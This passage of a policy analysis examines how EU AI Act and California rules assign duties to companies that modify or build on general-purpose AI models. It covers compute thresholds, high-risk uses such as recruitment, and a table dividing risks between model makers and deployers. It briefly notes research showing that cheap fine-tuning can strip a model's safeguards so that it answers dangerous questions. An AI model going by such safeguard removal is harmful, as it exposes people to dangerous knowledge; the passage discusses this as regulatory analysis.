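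Enforcing a rule on specialists is also difficult because there are too many for a regulator to know each one, as it can with frontier companies. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

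European law treats a company that changes a model differently from one that puts a model into a product. A company that changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission sets the threshold at a change that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

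Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company modifying it would need to use more than a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25, to come under the law. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model as large as Grok 3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the substitute is about 46 times lower than a third of the original figure. A model maker that keeps its figure secret can therefore cause its customers to come under the law with less compute.

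The threshold is relative because the same additional training data takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission chose a third because it expected that much further training to change a model significantly, in ways its original developer could not reasonably foresee.

If the original model poses no systemic risk, a modifier above the threshold needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary that cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the heavier duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

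The original developer remains the provider of the original model and keeps its existing documentation and risk duties. Its own later changes count as part of the same model, however much computing power they take. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company still builds the model into a product sold in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it never trained anything.

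The European Commission says modifiers will become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". That keeps the burden on small companies low, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and other studies in which it cheaply removed a model's safeguards while leaving most of its abilities intact. A company could therefore make Llama answer dangerous questions using less than a thirtieth of the computation that would make the company a provider.

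*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct approach, which compares the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. This could detect missing safeguards even after very little training. But someone would have to test each modified model, whereas a company can calculate the computing power it will use before training starts.

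### When a new purpose brings new duties

A downstream developer can also acquire duties without changing the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to a tool for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computing power it used.

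The boundary is unclear when employees use a general assistant to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. It is even less clear when an AI agent begins high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary AI users into providers of high-risk systems.

Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, Europe will have duties for both model makers and those who build on their models. These duties will not always resemble the pair of floors in the game, because the basic duties on model makers set no particular level of safety. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a model below the systemic-risk level, nearly all the safety duties will fall on that company, much as in the version of the game where a floor can backfire. California's SB 53 instead places duties on developers that train frontier models, regardless of how downstream developers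 use them.

### Which company can deal with which risk

Laufer and colleagues distinguish concerns that arise in many uses of a model, such as offensive stereotypes, from those specific to one field, such as medical malpractice. This distinction is useful for dividing duties between model makers and the companies that build on their models, because neither can prevent every harm.

| Risk | What the model maker can do | What the downstream developer can do |
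|---|---|---|
| knowledge useful for building weapons | leave it out of training, test for it, restrict access | block questions in its own product only |
| theft of the model's weights | secure its servers | nothing, unless it holds a copy |
| safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | limit fine-tuning on its own service | test the model again after changing it |
| unfair ranking of job applicants | reduce general bias | test the tool on real applications |
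| medical error | improve general accuracy and describe known limits | test with the patients, staff and equipment that will use it |

The model maker has to handle dangerous knowledge in a model. A hospital software company can stop its note-taking tool from answering questions about pathogens, but anyone can ask the same model through another product. If the company rents the model, it can't inspect the training data or remove anything from it. The model maker can, although Moonshot's experience with Kimi shows that removing material from training may remove only part of a skill.

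Errors in medical AI often arise only in use. CERRE describes a hospital with AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when a ward alarm should sound. The vendor of the risk system updates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm is still calibrated to the old scores and may now miss a patient who is getting worse, even if every system passed its own tests. The maker of a general-purpose model could not have found this fault before release, because it depends on how one hospital connected its systems.

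Both the model maker and the downstream developer need to pay attention to fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues report a study in which training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The downstream developer is the one that knows it has changed the model, but it may know too little about the original to recognise what has gone wrong. The model maker knows the original but can't foresee every change, and it loses control over fine-tuning if it publishes the weights.

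Williams and colleagues would first require model makers to reduce the risks of later modification, and would offer voluntary guidance to both model makers and the downstream developers who modify their models. They would add duties for selected downstream developers only if those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They found few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Incident reports that identified the original model and any later changes to it would help regulators decide which downstream developers should have duties.
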